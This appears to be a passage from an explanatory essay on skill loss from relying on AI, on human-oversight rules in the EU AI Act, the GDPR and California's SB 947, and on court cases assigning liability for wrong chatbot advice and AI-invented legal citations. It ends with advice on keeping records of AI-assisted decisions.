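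These belong in training sessions, like the tests with planted errors. Counsellors could also answer real questions unaided, as long as they check their answers before giving them to the client. Where the AI clearly improves care, a hospital has a similar reason to use simulation rather than switch the AI off while treating patients.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Most people are worse at mental arithmetic because they use calculators, and few regret it. Van de Sande and colleagues call this kind of change skill reallocation, in which people practise one part of their work less and give more attention to others. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider skill reallocation harmful only if the organisation fails to preserve what people need when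 the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often people will have to work without the AI. Suppose it adds g points to the detection rate when it is on, and lost skill takes away l points when it is off. Using it raises the overall rate if it is available for more than this share of examinations:

l ÷ (g + l)

The Polish rate fell 6.0 points, from 28.4% to 22.4%. If that was entirely lost skill, and AI adds to the original rate the 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues cite from a review of 20 trials, AI has to be available for at least 43% of examinations to make up for the loss. But they suspect that trials exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors who worked without AI in those trials may already have lost skill by using it. If so, the 8.1 points should be added to the reduced rate, giving 30.5%, and AI would have to be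 available for 74% of examinations. A clinic where AI almost never fails would gain on either estimate, but one that has it on alternate days would gain on the first and lose on the second.

The sum leaves out rare, serious failures. A cyberattack could cut off every doctor in a hospital from the software at once, and a few skills, such as resuscitation, are needed too urgently to wait until it is restored. The sum also leaves out trainees. An experienced counsellor can stop memorising drug tiers and still recognise an implausible answer, but a new counsellor who never learned them may miss it.

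The retiree has little to lose by handing over the search. She chooses a plan once a year and never had much skill at comparing 39 drug lists. She has more to lose by handing over the decision about how much her cardiologist matters to her, because she will face similar choices for the rest of her life.

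## Assigning responsibility for the final decision

If the retiree enrols in a plan because the assistant wrongly listed her cardiologist as in-network, she bears the cost of the mistake. Often, though, one person follows the advice and another is harmed by it. A counsellor may pass the same mistake on to a client, or an employer may dismiss somebody because software flagged him.

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a human to make or check the final decision. This makes someone responsible, but it prevents mistakes only if that person can spot them.

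### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems with "high-risk" uses. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
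- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The provider can build these safeguards into the system or specify steps for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

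Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. But the Act only requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of it, and research on automation suggests that telling people about the bias does not reliably prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, the bias can depend on both the screen the provider designs and the number of cases the deployer expects a reviewer to complete.

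### Why most personal assistants fall outside it

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main high-risk areas, including recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A system that a European insurer uses to price a customer's health cover is therefore high-risk, but a general assistant that the customer uses to compare policies normally is not, even though its advice may affect her just as much.

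According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to decide whom to dismiss could have to meet design requirements for a model it did not build.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500 noted that these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards appear. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have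 their own rule.

Some lighter duties already cover general assistants. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 providers have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Organisations that use AI must also take steps to help their staff understand it. Neither duty requires anyone to check an assistant's advice.

### When a human decision is only a formality

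Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but people usually still have the right to have a human step in.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on everything, and regulators have tried to prevent this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes official guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that a decision someone has merely "rubber-stamped" still counts as automated.

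The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 could therefore apply to the score even though the bank formally made the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so the current text may have changed.

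California has written a similar distinction into employment law. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* describes two levels of reliance. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

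In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software that reads timecards reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer finds in his file that he is on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the report against him.

An employer that relied primarily on such a system must also tell the employee so in writing, state that a human corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

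Unlike the AI Act, SB 947 covers any AI recommendation that assists a human decision with a material effect on people. It would therefore probably cover a manager who asks a general chatbot whether to fire someone. It does not cover hiring or promotion, although a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 did. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

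| Rule | What the human must be able to do, or do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, question, override and stop the system | How well people must catch errors for oversight to be effective |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Play more than a token part in the decision | How much influence an automated score can have |
| California, SB 947 | Corroborate the result from evidence | When an employer relies "primarily" on the system, which the law does not define |

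SB 947 is the easiest to check because the reviewer must point to evidence. The other two depend more on judging what someone was thinking.

### The objection that people cannot do the job

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, a government can therefore adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that a human is in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

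The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of time. Suppose attendance software flags 100 workers a month for chronic absence, and ten of them were on protected leave. Checking a personnel file takes five minutes, so checking all 100 takes more than eight hours. If the employer gives its reviewer two hours, she can check 24. Unless the flags show which cases are doubtful, she will find two or three of the ten mistakes on average, however careful she is. The employer can still say that a human reviewed every case. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with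 algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green made the same point about reviewers of banned Gmail accounts, who have many cases and tight schedules.

Green wrote before ChatGPT appeared, but the experiments with planted errors support much of his case, since even trained people often followed wrong advice. However, people rejected more wrong advice when they received payment with feedback, and under some forms of cognitive forcing, so the experiments do not show that oversight is useless. Whether a human reviewer is a safeguard depends on the reviewer, the task and the working conditions, all of which an organisation can test.

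Green similarly wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to track how often people override the algorithm afterwards. The employer could first give its reviewer the eight hours, then plant wrong flags in a training session and set in advance the share she has to catch. If reviewers cannot reach that share even with enough time, their signatures will not make the software fit to use.

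Article 14 could support such tests, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on the article, but the EU-wide technical standards are still to come. If those standards require only a warning about automation bias, Green's objection will apply to them too.

### An airline's chatbot and a lawyer's citations

Courts have already had to decide who pays for wrong AI advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

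In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares.

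The decision has limits as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

Lawyers who file invented citations have been treated very differently. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him, he filed two more documents with false citations.

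In February 2026, Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case as a result. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the costs of exposing the citations. She did not object to his using AI, but held that even on his own account he had broken the rules by submitting cases he had not read.

| | Air Canada | New York trademark case |
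|---|---|---|
| Who followed the AI | A customer | A lawyer |
| How that person could have found the error | Read the linked page | Look up the cases |
| Was it that person's job to check? | No | Yes |
| Who bore the cost | The airline | The lawyer and his client |

The results differed because of whose job it was to make sure the information was right. Ease of checking does not explain the difference, since both the customer and the lawyer could have found the mistake quite easily. The airline had published its own rules to a customer who was entitled to believe them. The lawyer was vouching for the citations to a court, and he had a duty to read them however he had found them.

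Signing a document without reading it can itself be an offence. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in the National Law Review, describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. The judge treated signs of AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties, and made him and his client jointly liable for the penalty.

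Courts may also consider a person's working conditions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault for false citations and imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility.

Under the tribunal's reasoning, an insurer would be responsible, as Air Canada was, if its own chatbot wrongly told the retiree that her cardiologist was in the network. Her claim would be weaker if a general assistant had told her this, because the insurer would not have made the statement. The Canadian and New York decisions do not settle what the assistant's maker would owe her. A counsellor who passes on the assistant's answer is vouching for it to a client, much as the lawyer did to the court. The counsellor's office should assume that it will have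 to answer for what she says.

### What to record

When a decision goes wrong, an organisation needs to be able to show whether the human had a real chance to catch the mistake. It should record the following for each important decision, or for a random sample if there are too many.

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Who decided, and who set that person's workload | The first person may have had no authority to reject the advice, or no time to check it |
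| What the decider saw, including the assistant's exact answer and any evidence opened | The assistant may answer differently if someone asks again later |
| How long the decider had, and how long the decision took | A two-minute review cannot include a five-minute check |
| Whether the decider overruled the assistant, and why | The reasons show whether people are finding real mistakes |

An override rate, like an acceptance rate, means little unless the organisation knows which advice was wrong. If the reviewer of attendance flags overturns three in 100, she may have found three of the ten mistakes, or picked three flags at random and probably found none.

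The organisation can estimate how many mistakes got through by having a second person recheck a random sample of accepted advice without seeing the first person's decision. Even if a sample of only 50 cases contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. When the recheck finds mistakes, the time records help show whether the reviewer was careless or her manager gave her more cases than anyone could check.
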